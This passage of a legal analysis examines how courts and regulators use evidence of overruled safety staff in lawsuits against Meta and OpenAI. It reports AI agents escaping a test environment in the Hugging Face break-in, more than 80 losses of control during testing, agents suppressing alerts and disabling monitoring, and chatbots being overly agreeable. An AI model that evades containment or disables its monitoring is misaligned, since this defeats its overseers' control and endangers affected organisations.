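A bigger problem for the Raines is that the compressed tests covered catastrophic risks, so more time might have revealed nothing about how ChatGPT would treat a suicidal teenager over months of conversation. The parents' case would be much stronger if discovery turned up a request to test long emotional conversations and Altman's refusal.

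OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 response, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The claim about directing him to help could also support his parents' case, because they can ask why the conversations continued after so many signs of danger.

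California law also limits who can recover punitive damages after a death. In the Pinto case, Lilly Gray's family could not recover them because they had sued for their own loss. Her estate could have sought them, since she lived for a few days after the crash. Adam Raine's parents have brought a claim on his behalf as well as their own, which keeps punitive damages available.

The case appears to be still pending as of early December 2026, with no public finding on Altman's conduct. It is one of many, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October.

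### When an executive is personally liable

Suing an executive personally is different from using the executive's decision to punish the company. Officers are not liable for a company's wrongs merely because they run the company. The plaintiff generally has to show that they directed the wrong or took part in it.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims against Mark Zuckerberg personally in the federal social media litigation on roughly this ground. In April 2024 she rejected the argument that his fame and influence gave him a personal duty to reveal Instagram's dangers. That November she rejected the plaintiffs' attempt to hold him liable as a corporate officer, because "control of corporate activity alone is insufficient". The claims against Meta continued. The Raines' allegation against Altman is more specific because it describes something he did, but it may be hard to prove.

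### What directors and officers must watch for

Shareholders can sue directors and officers for failing to supervise a company. Any money recovered normally goes to the company, so these claims do not compensate an injured user. Delaware's rules matter most because many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are organised there.

Delaware directors breach their duty of oversight if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore what they learn from it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no procedure for receiving such reports. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed. In 2021,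 a lower Delaware court also let claims proceed against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no regular process for monitoring aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

An AI company whose board never discusses harm to users could face a similar claim. A board with a safety committee that receives regular reports is much less exposed to one, even if its decisions turn out badly. In 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed claims against McDonald's directors over sexual harassment at the company because they had responded to the warnings, which was enough whether or not the response succeeded.

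In an earlier ruling in the McDonald's case, the same court held that officers also have a duty of oversight, usually limited to their own area. The defendant was the company's head of human resources. By the same logic, a chief safety officer at a Delaware company who learns of a serious danger may have a duty to report it upward, and an executive who tells that officer to keep it from the board may also be breaching a duty.

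## How judges and juries have weighed evidence of overruled staff

In 2026 Meta went through four trials, in Santa Fe, Los Angeles, Nashville and Oakland, in which jurors saw its internal messages or heard from its former staff. All four were mainly about social media. Two ended in verdicts and two in settlements. Only the Santa Fe case, brought by New Mexico, also led to an order about generative AI, and the judge explained that order in three paragraphs.

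### The New Mexico verdict

A New Mexico jury had to decide whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its social media platforms. *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (Poritz, 2026) reports the opening statements. The state's lawyer said Meta knew internally that youth safety was not its priority, whatever it told the public. Meta's lawyer replied that the company had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards. Meta could therefore have won without disputing any staff warnings if jurors had believed it told the public much the same thing.

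The jury did not believe it, and in March 2026 chose the highest possible penalty, $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, for a total of $375 million. The violations were counted by person rather than by false statement. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court instructed jurors to determine how many under-18s in the state had used the platforms because nobody properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. For comparison, Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024.

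That calculation would have been the same even if no executive had rejected a safety recommendation. Internal evidence is more likely to have affected the jury's choice of the maximum penalty, since jurors who thought Meta had made an honest mistake would probably have chosen a lower one. But the jury gave no reasons, so this is a guess.

*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reported that jurors had determined that Meta "knowingly harmed children's mental health". The presiding judge, Bryan Biedscheid, described the verdict more narrowly, as being about what Meta disclosed. He had kept most of the evidence about harm to the state as a whole out of the jury phase to avoid confusing the two questions.

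### Internal research as proof of knowledge

Biedscheid decided the second phase himself. On August 6, 2026, he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the general public shares. New Mexico has two versions of this claim, one from a statute and one from earlier court decisions. The statute applies only to someone who creates a nuisance "knowingly", so Meta's internal research was important.

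| Date | Document | What Meta's staff had written |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Internal report | Features such as autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like" |
| June 2019 | Internal tests | Teenagers made up 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" |
| May 2020 | "Teen Fundamentals" presentation | Teenagers' attraction to novelty and reward made them "very vulnerable"; fewer notifications meant less time spent |
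| October 2020 | Employee's chat message | The "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 percent of violating connections between adults and minors |
| August 2022 | "Late Night Use" presentation | 18.3 percent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviours associated with problematic use |
| June 2023 | "Youth Well-being" presentation | The youngest users felt the most interference with their lives |

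Hardly any of this evidence resembles the Larkfield researcher's email. It is mostly measurements and summaries of research ("Teen Fundamentals" drew on nearly 80 of Meta's own studies), and Biedscheid describes no occasion on which an executive refused a request from the staff who produced it. A plaintiff can evidently prove what a company knew without proving that an executive overruled anyone. Research that reports percentages, as Meta's did, is also harder to dismiss than one person's worry or a feeling, which was all OpenAI's testers had about the April 2025 update.

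The finding has a weakness, though. Biedscheid relied on the state's expert witnesses to connect the research to what Meta knew. One of them, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that Meta was aware that addiction and problematic use were "a concern", which is not quite the same as knowing that a product is harmful. Damon McCoy went further and said that Meta knew about the harms. Biedscheid found that Meta had designed its features to maximise engagement and that they harmed teenagers, but his legal conclusions do not separately discuss the word "knowingly". An appeals court might want them to. The omission may not matter much, because the older version of the claim does not require knowledge and Biedscheid found that Meta's conduct met both versions.

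Proof that the platforms caused harm came mostly from outside the company. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's schoolchildren and estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that would not have existed without social media. Meta's experts answered that studies had not definitively established that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid thought these experts had looked at too little of the evidence. But Ward's estimate covers all social media, and teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram. Biedscheid accounted for this partly by reducing the amount Meta had to pay.

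### What Biedscheid ordered and what he left alone

The state wanted Meta to fund a 15-year programme. Biedscheid allowed five years, reasoning that a longer plan would treat harms that do not exist yet. He set the fund at $567 million, with about three quarters for treatment. The fund's purpose is to repair harm, though some reports called it a fine.

For five years, Meta must also limit under-18s in New Mexico to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. It must hide "like" counts from them unless a parent agrees otherwise, and stop most push notifications at night and during school hours.

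Biedscheid left autoplay, infinite scroll and the recommendation algorithms as they were. He agreed with the state that these features help make the platforms addictive, and Meta's own 2018 report had singled out the first two. But he had no power over Meta's competitors, which use the same features, and he worried about the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. So even very good evidence that a company knew a feature was harmful may not get the feature removed.

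Meta has said it will appeal. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond, so teenagers in New Mexico may wait a long time for some of these changes.

### The chatbot order

Biedscheid cites only one witness on harm from Meta's chatbots. Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, testified that adults and teenagers can misuse the chatbots to create sexualised interactions.

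Biedscheid based his decision to intervene on Meta's own defence. The company had spent much of both phases explaining how often teenagers got around its age checks and other safety tools, yet he wrote that it "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as instructed. He concluded that harmful misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". Meta must therefore "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and under-18s in New Mexico. It must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such interactions with someone under 18.

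Biedscheid's judgment does not mention Mark Zuckerberg, the 2024 messages about AI companions, the objections from child-safety staff or the refusal of parental controls. His chatbot order does not require an off switch for parents. The judgment does not confirm the state's claim that Zuckerberg rejected his staff's advice. Biedscheid did not need that claim, because a company should foresee obvious misuse whether or not its staff have warned about it.

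This reasoning could help people suing over other chatbots, since a company cannot easily blame users for breaking rules it expected them to break. But it is one state trial judge's view, and no other court has to follow it.

The order's wording may also cause problems. Read literally, a ban on discussing a sexualised interaction with a minor could stop an adult from telling a chatbot about being abused as a child. The word "prevent" also sets a demanding standard, given that Meta's chatbots broke its content policies up to 67 percent of the time in internal tests.

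### The dispute over cosmetic filters

The clearest override in any of these trials was about photo filters on Instagram. In 2019 Instagram's leaders were discussing whether to lift a temporary ban on filters that mimicked plastic surgery. Instagram's policy, communications and well-being teams preferred to keep the ban while they gathered more data on possible harm to teenage girls, according to emails described in The Star's *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026). Nick Clegg, then a Meta vice president, warned that the company would "rightly" be accused of "putting growth over responsibility" if it lifted the ban. Margaret Gould Stewart, the vice president of product design, sought support for a permanent ban, Rolling Stone India reported.

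Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, preferred to allow the filters but not recommend them to users, and Meta did so. Zuckerberg described this to the Los Angeles jury as "the balance we came to", according to NPR.

This case meets all five conditions of an executive override. Well-being staff made a specific recommendation, it reached the chief executive, he decided against it, and the product changed. The compromise gave staff some of what they wanted, but users could still choose to use the filters. The evidence is also far better than the second-hand "Mark decision" message about chatbots, because Zuckerberg has explained this decision himself under oath.

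He told the Los Angeles jury that there was too little evidence of harm and that he has a "high bar" for limiting people's expression, according to Education Week (2026). In a recorded deposition shown to the New Mexico jury, he likewise said he had not found the "anecdotal examples" convincing and complained of constant pressure to "censor our services", Fortune (2026) reported.

This is a better answer than the one OpenAI's executives reportedly gave to the monitoring emails, because it addresses the danger rather than the schedule. If Zuckerberg honestly believed it, he did not consciously disregard a known harm. But it doesn't really answer his staff's proposal to keep the ban while they collected evidence, because the lack of evidence was part of their case for waiting. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, also pointed out that all 18 outside experts Meta consulted had raised concerns.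 Raising a concern is weaker than recommending a ban, but concerns from all 18 experts should have counted for more than a few anecdotes.

Mosseri's defence was more practical. He testified that Instagram had tried to allow only effects that a person could recreate with makeup and had "trouble defining that line".

The same dispute came up in Nashville in August 2026, in Tennessee's lawsuit over social media. According to Hughes (2026), in *Multiple Meta executives were against cosmetic beauty filters, Tennessee jury hears*, jurors saw emails from 2020 in which several executives opposed the beauty filters and planned to confront Zuckerberg about them. According to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*, a former executive who oversaw responsible innovation at Meta testified that Zuckerberg dismissed her thoughts about the filters' harm to teenagers. She also said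 that Meta employees generally mean well on user safety.

The second statement made her a more credible witness, because someone with a grudge would probably have left it out. It also helps Meta answer the charge that nobody there cared. It helps Meta less on the filters themselves, because the staff's good intentions don't matter much if the chief executive made the decision. Her account of being dismissed is also limited as evidence, since people who lose an argument often feel that nobody listened, and Zuckerberg may have listened and disagreed.

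Biedscheid wrote that he had considered the relevant evidence from both phases of the New Mexico case, which included Zuckerberg's deposition, but he did not mention cosmetic filters. The Nashville jury never reached a verdict, but the Los Angeles jury did.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. In March 2026 the jury ordered Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay her $6 million, according to the Oman Observer's *Meta on trial over claims it addicted children to social media*. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

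Kaley's case connects an overruled recommendation to an injury more directly than most. She often used the cosmetic filters and alleged that they contributed to her body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with imagined or minor flaws in one's appearance. Staff had wanted to ban those filters partly because they might harm girls like her. Zuckerberg testified for about six hours and told jurors that these were "complicated decisions" and that it was "not surprising" that people disagreed about them, according to Quartz.

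The filter emails may not have decided the case. The jury also held Google liable, and Google had no part in Instagram's decision about filters. Something else must have persuaded jurors about YouTube, and it may have persuaded them about Instagram too. Kaley's main complaint was that both companies had designed their products to hook young users, and a juror could have voted for her on that basis alone.

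### Blunt messages in the Tennessee trial

Jurors in Tennessee's trial also had to weigh an angry chat message against its author's explanation of it. Thomas Wynter, a senior researcher at Meta who studied how people use its products, had written in an internal chat, "I feel like I'm in a tobacco company strategy meeting." When more than 40 state attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, he called their allegations "somewhat hard to refute". Jurors saw both messages, according to MLex (2026).

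In a recorded deposition, Wynter struggled to explain the tobacco remark. He said he had been trying to "guilt" his manager into getting him engineers for work on reducing harmful content. This is quite believable, since staff who have to lobby for resources have a reason to exaggerate, and a vivid comparison may be more of a bargaining tactic than a considered opinion. Wynter also said he believed in Meta's efforts to reduce harmful content and that the company had made surprising progress in 2024.

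The judge, Russell Perkins, told jurors that Wynter is not a lawyer and that they should not treat his remark about the lawsuits as a legal judgement. Wynter wrote the remark after the states had sued, so it also cannot be used to show that Meta had any earlier warning.

In the most useful of Wynter's messages, one of the duller ones, he wrote that the algorithm was tuned to maximise engagement for teenagers as much as for everyone else. This is a factual claim about the product from someone in a position to know, and it does not depend on his mood.

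Jurors also saw a 2018 email in which Guy Rosen, a senior security executive, told Mosseri that direct messages on Instagram were "where all the bad stuff happens". Meta introduced a filter for nude images in direct messages in April 2024. Mosseri testified that he had started the exchange to find out what safety tools Instagram's messaging had, and that the company was balancing safety against users' privacy. The email is strong proof of notice, but the lines shown to the jury contain no proposal that anyone could have rejected. The gap of about six years between the email and the filter looks more like slowness, or a low priority, than a decision to overrule staff.

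Meta's own staff disagreed, so a plaintiff who quotes only Wynter presents one side of the argument. Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies* reports that a former Facebook safety executive criticised Meta's definition of "problematic use" as deficient and short of data. Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told* reports that another safety executive could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but believed there was no evidence of anything beyond problematic use. Miki Rothschild, a Meta executive, called teenagers' safety and privacy the company's top priorities. The state countered with an internal chat suggesting that staff had weighed protections for teenagers against publicity and return on investment (Swift, 2026, *Meta executive, Tennessee expert offer different views of teen protection priorities*).

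### Arturo Béjar in Oakland

The federal trial in Oakland, the largest of the four, began on August 18, 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of hooking young users on social media and misleading the public about safety. Those four and 25 other states also accused Meta of collecting data from children under 13. The jury's verdict would have been advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would have made the final decision.

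The states' first witness was Arturo Béjar, an engineering director at Meta from 2009 to 2015 and a contractor on Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. Meta had tried to keep him off the stand, which Gonzalez Rogers called a "Hail Mary" attempt to get rid of a strong witness, according to OPB's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026).

Béjar said that Zuckerberg had created a culture in which it was "practically impossible" to deliver safety features. But when Zuckerberg made something a priority, "mountains move in months", according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026). Béjar also testified that Meta had the technology to flag potentially millions of users who might be under 13, but adopted a "don't ask, don't tell" policy because it would be more profitable in the long run.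 He called the tool that reminds users to take a break "designed to fail", because it is off by default. In NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), he compared such settings to an air bag that a driver must switch on before every trip.

Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, got several concessions from him on cross-examination:

- Meta employs hundreds of people to work on safety, including some Béjar considered well qualified.
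- None of the safety risks he had worked on had been "solved".
- He had not worked directly with Zuckerberg in his second period at the company.
- As an outside contractor, he had lacked access to some resources.

The concession about Zuckerberg did the most damage. Béjar had dealt with him dozens of times, but his account of what Zuckerberg wanted between 2019 and 2021 must depend partly on colleagues and inference. The concession that no risk had been solved could help either side. Stekloff apparently wanted to show that the problems are hard, which is true, but they could also have been neglected.

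Much of Béjar's evidence was about culture, which can explain why staff stop asking for things but does not identify a recommendation that somebody turned down. His October 2021 email to Zuckerberg is more definite because it raised safety concerns directly with the chief executive. But Béjar wrote it in response to Zuckerberg's public denial that Meta put profit before safety. The states would have needed earlier documents, such as the internal studies Béjar said he had seen, to show what Zuckerberg knew when he made that denial.

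Jurors then heard recorded testimony from Elena Davis, a Meta researcher. She read from her own report that the company could change Facebook to have "less potential to be habit-forming". The report is useful evidence that a safer design was possible, though the states would still have had to show who received it and what they did about it.

### The settlement

On August 26, a little over a week into the Oakland trial, Meta settled, agreeing to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026) and to add child-safety measures to its platforms (CBS News, *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion*, 2026). Tennessee's case also ended in a settlement (Hall, *Internal Meta documents were at the center*, 2026).

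The settlement decided no facts. Gonzalez Rogers never ruled on whether Béjar was right about Zuckerberg, and the jury never gave its advice.

The size of the payment, and how soon it followed his testimony, are weak evidence that the testimony was devastating. Meta's revenue is around $200 billion a year, so $17.1 billion is roughly one month's worth, and it ended claims from nearly every state at once. Some of those claims were about children's data and would have been just as dangerous to Meta if its executives had accepted every safety recommendation. Meta had also seen most of the states' documents long before the trial began. The testimony may have affected the timing or amount of the settlement, but nobody outside the negotiations can say by how much.

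### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

In the spring of 2026, Gonzalez Rogers had also presided over the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning the charitable mission for which he had helped to fund it. He was not suing over an injury to a user, so the legal question was different, even though the case may seem a closer comparison than those about Instagram because OpenAI makes generative AI.

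Testimony that leaders neglected safety could be relevant to a claim like Musk's, because a company that promised to develop AI safely may break that promise by ignoring its safety staff, even if nobody is hurt. A company could also keep its founding promises and still release a chatbot that injures somebody. A result for either side in Musk's case is therefore a poor guide to how a jury would treat a safety memo in the ChatGPT injury cases.

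### Comparing the cases

| Case | Product | Main evidence from inside Meta | Result | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, jury phase | Social media | Testimony from Béjar; Zuckerberg's deposition | $375 million | None |
| New Mexico, judge's phase | Social media, with a short order on generative AI chatbots | Internal research | $567 million and five years of measures; Meta says it will appeal | Yes, with no mention of overruled staff |
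| *K.G.M.* | Social media | Emails about cosmetic filters; testimony from Zuckerberg and Mosseri | $6 million from Meta and Google; Meta has appealed | None |
| Tennessee | Social media | Emails about filters; Wynter's chats | Settlement | None |
| Oakland | Social media | Testimony from Béjar and Davis | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion | None |

Evidence of overruled staff was prominent in court and in press coverage, but it is absent from the only written explanation of a result. Biedscheid relied on measurements by Meta's researchers and on outside experts. He may have found the disputes among executives unimportant or had enough evidence without them, since judges often leave out evidence they believe but do not need.

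These cases may also be a poor guide to how generative AI companies will fare. Meta had studied teenagers for years and had large surveys and tests from its researchers. A company with a new chatbot may have only a few messages from worried staff and one set of red-teaming results. A plaintiff would then have to rely much more on evidence of the dispute between staff and executives, and these cases offer the least guidance on how judges and juries weigh that evidence.

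It is even harder to tell from the jury verdicts than from the judgment which evidence mattered. In California, nine of twelve jurors can decide a civil case, and they do not have to agree on their reasons. In Los Angeles, the filter emails might have persuaded three of them, Kaley's own testimony another three and the experts the other three, so there may be no document that persuaded the jury as a whole.

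## How regulators use internal dissent

An injured user who sues has to prove that a chatbot caused her injury, but a state can often sue over the same product without proving that it injured any particular person. Its attorney general acts for the public and can ask a judge to stop a practice before anyone is hurt. Staff warnings are therefore more useful to a regulator, who can use them to show what a company knew without also having to prove what caused one person's illness or death.

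### Deception, unfairness and public nuisance

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes the state's definition of a deceptive act as one "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances". Suppose Larkfield advertises that its companion never discusses medicine. The researcher's 31 bad chats would be evidence that the advertisement is false, even if its writers had never heard of his tests. The state could sue in the week of the launch, before any user had stopped taking her medicine.

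A practice can be unfair without a false statement and, in many cases, without any intent. Florida's courts ask whether the practice causes substantial injury, whether benefits to consumers or competition outweigh that injury, and whether consumers could reasonably have avoided it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies much the same test. A rejected recommendation is relevant to the last two questions. If a short delay would have removed the danger, launching on time gave users only a little extra use of the product. Users also could not avoid a danger that only Larkfield's staff knew about.

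Public nuisance claims concern ongoing harm, because the main remedy is an order to end it. Recent dissent is therefore more useful as evidence than old dissent. If Larkfield repaired its filter in April, the March email doesn't show that users are in danger in December, but a November message reporting that the repair had failed might. What the company knew can also matter. When California cities and counties sued the makers of lead paint, the state's Court of Appeal required proof that the companies had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing of the hazard. In New Mexico, Meta's internal research similarly served as evidence of what the company knew.

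Even where the state can win without proving intent, the company's state of mind affects the penalty. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and "willful" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. That is far easier to prove than the standard for punitive damages in Florida, which Jeremy Banner's estate failed to meet in its case against Tesla. A warning too weak to justify punitive damages in a private lawsuit may therefore still increase what a company owes the state.

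### Demands for records before a lawsuit

The Hugging Face break-in shows how a regulator's demands can build up before a lawsuit. On August 4, 2026, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI. They complained that OpenAI had run its agent without the filters it normally uses to stop models from attempting dangerous hacking, and had failed to check that the test environment was sealed off. The coalition had 15 members, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

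A judge can enforce a subpoena, unlike a letter, which a company can decline to answer. California served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September as part of a formal investigation, which it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state sued 47 days after the date Xinhua gives for the subpoena. New Mexico, by comparison, had more than two years of documents and testimony before its trial against Meta. A state that sues as quickly as California did gets a judge to supervise disclosure, but it must write its complaint with little information from inside the company.

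### California's complaint against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. He pleads the facts on "information and belief", meaning the state believes them to be true but does not claim to know them first-hand. No court has decided any of them.

Bonta alleges that the break-in was the "predictable result" of an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Those priorities are not illegal, but the allegation matters because OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments. If managers routinely told staff to hurry, those assurances look less like an honest mistake. The obvious place to look for evidence of such pressure is the executives' reported reply to the two employees who emailed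 about monitoring.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Breaking an internal policy is not unlawful in itself, but it can make a company's public claim that it follows the policy false. The strength of this charge depends on which policy Bonta means. Skipping a test that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires would breach the framework, but rejecting the Safety Advisory Group's advice would not.

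Similarly, Bonta doesn't have to choose between his claims that OpenAI "ignored" and "missed" signs of the agents' escape, because either may be enough for an unfairness claim. The difference would matter a lot to a plaintiff seeking punitive damages, since a person can't consciously disregard a sign she missed.

The opening of the complaint makes little use of the employees' own words. Bonta quotes "current and former employees of OpenAI" as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The statement is a forecast about AI in general, though a serious one from people who know the technology. It does not mention the test environment that failed or propose a safeguard that an executive could have refused. If the employees published the statement, it is also poor evidence that OpenAI concealed anything, since the public could read it.

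Bonta's strongest allegation is that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, according to the account of the complaint in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He says OpenAI admitted the total to his office, so the company will find it hard to dispute.

The gap does not prove deception by itself. Silence about an incident is misleading only if the company's other statements gave a false impression, for example by implying that the 27 were the full list. "Lost control" could describe incidents as different as an agent opening a forbidden web page and an agent breaking into a database of medical records. Bonta complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents, so the state may not know how serious most of them were.

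The size of the penalty depends heavily on how the judge counts violations. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted each person misled, as the jury did in New Mexico, a million Californians would bring the total to $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices, pay restitution and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

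According to Bonta, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If this is true, OpenAI had given him few or none of its internal emails when he sued, his account of its culture must rest on other sources, and the company still holds the best evidence for or against him. But OpenAI had only 47 days, and a slow response can look like obstruction.

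OpenAI disputes the charge that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. OpenAI says that since July it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened safeguards and set up a framework for disclosing further incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

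The point about other laboratories fairly answers the claim that OpenAI was unusually reckless, but not the claim that it misled people about its own safeguards, which could be true even if every rival had done the same. The safety improvements matter more to the nuisance claim, since a judge has less reason to order a company to fix something it has already fixed. Bonta has a reply, since Boone reports that he cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it uses internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

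California may also be able to rely on a promise from OpenAI. In 2025 the state investigated OpenAI's plan to restructure and obtained concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A record of leaders rejecting safety advice to meet a release date would be hard for OpenAI to reconcile with that promise. But one rejected recommendation would not break it, because prioritizing safety doesn't mean accepting every recommendation.

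### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on June 1, 2026. In its announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accused the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings". The complaint describes a lot of dissent from inside OpenAI, but Florida took it from public sources. More than 20 footnotes cite a single New Yorker article from April 2026. Others cite press reports, a podcast, former employees' public statements, and testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

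The most specific item is that, according to the article, Altman told OpenAI's president in 2023 that the company's top lawyer had advised that a new model did not need a safety review. Asked about this, the lawyer replied, "ugh … confused where sam got that impression." The lawyer was best placed to know what he had advised, so his reply is good evidence that Altman was wrong. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI deceived consumers, because Altman was talking to a colleague.

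Another allegation fits a deception claim better because it contrasts a public promise with private conduct. OpenAI announced that its Superalignment team would receive 20 percent of the company's computing power. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the team received 1 to 2 percent, and quotes a researcher who said that most of this was on the oldest machines "with the worst chips". But Florida must also show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers to their detriment, and few people are likely to have chosen ChatGPT because of a research team's computing budget.

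Florida also alleges, without giving a source, that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. This is the complaint's clearest allegation of an executive override. Adam Raine's parents had already made the same allegation in their lawsuit, which Florida cites elsewhere. Florida may be repeating their claim, so the two complaints should not count as two pieces of evidence.

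Some of Florida's evidence helps both sides. In 2023 OpenAI published a technical report warning that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes. The report is strong evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, but publishing it makes it harder for Florida to argue that the company concealed the danger. Florida can reply that ordinary users read advertisements, not technical reports, and that the advertisements it cites did not disclose that ChatGPT could be wrong.

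### The eight states and the nonprofits

On October 14, 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), first published by Platformer, reports that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general and that the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023.

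Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and of failing to disclose known risks. Neither report mentions an internal warning or an overruled employee. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, summarised her case: "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice". She compares the company's promises with the chatbot's behaviour, which anyone can test. A state can prove deception this way without internal emails, although emails would help show that the company knew.

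The suits also reach beyond ChatGPT. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states complain of "cyberhacking agents" and that some want to restrict AI models that improve themselves unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. Staff warnings about loss of control might support that request better than evidence about teenagers' conversations, which would have little bearing on it. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

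Private groups can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. On November 12, four nonprofits used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks only a court order, since private plaintiffs cannot collect the statute's civil penalties. Unlike the attorney general, they must also show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits rely heavily on executives' public statements, such as the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". These statements are strong evidence that the executives knew of the risk, but because they were public, they do little to show that the executives hid it.

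| Lawsuit | Main claims | Evidence from inside the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | Unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, public nuisance | Emails and messages quoted in the press; testimony from Musk's case; former employees' statements |
| Eight states, October 2026 | Breach of consumer-protection laws | None mentioned in the news reports |
| Four nonprofits, November 12, 2026 | Unfair competition | Mainly executives' public statements |
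| California, November 16, 2026 | Unfair competition, public nuisance | OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control; a warning by current and former employees |

So far, then, the suits make little use of internal records that a regulator obtained for itself. Discovery could change this quickly.

### The FTC's orders on AI companions

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain what they do about the effects of AI companions on children and teenagers. The seven were Alphabet (Google's owner), Character Technologies, Instagram, its owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its questions included how the companies develop and approve characters and how they test for harm before and after release.

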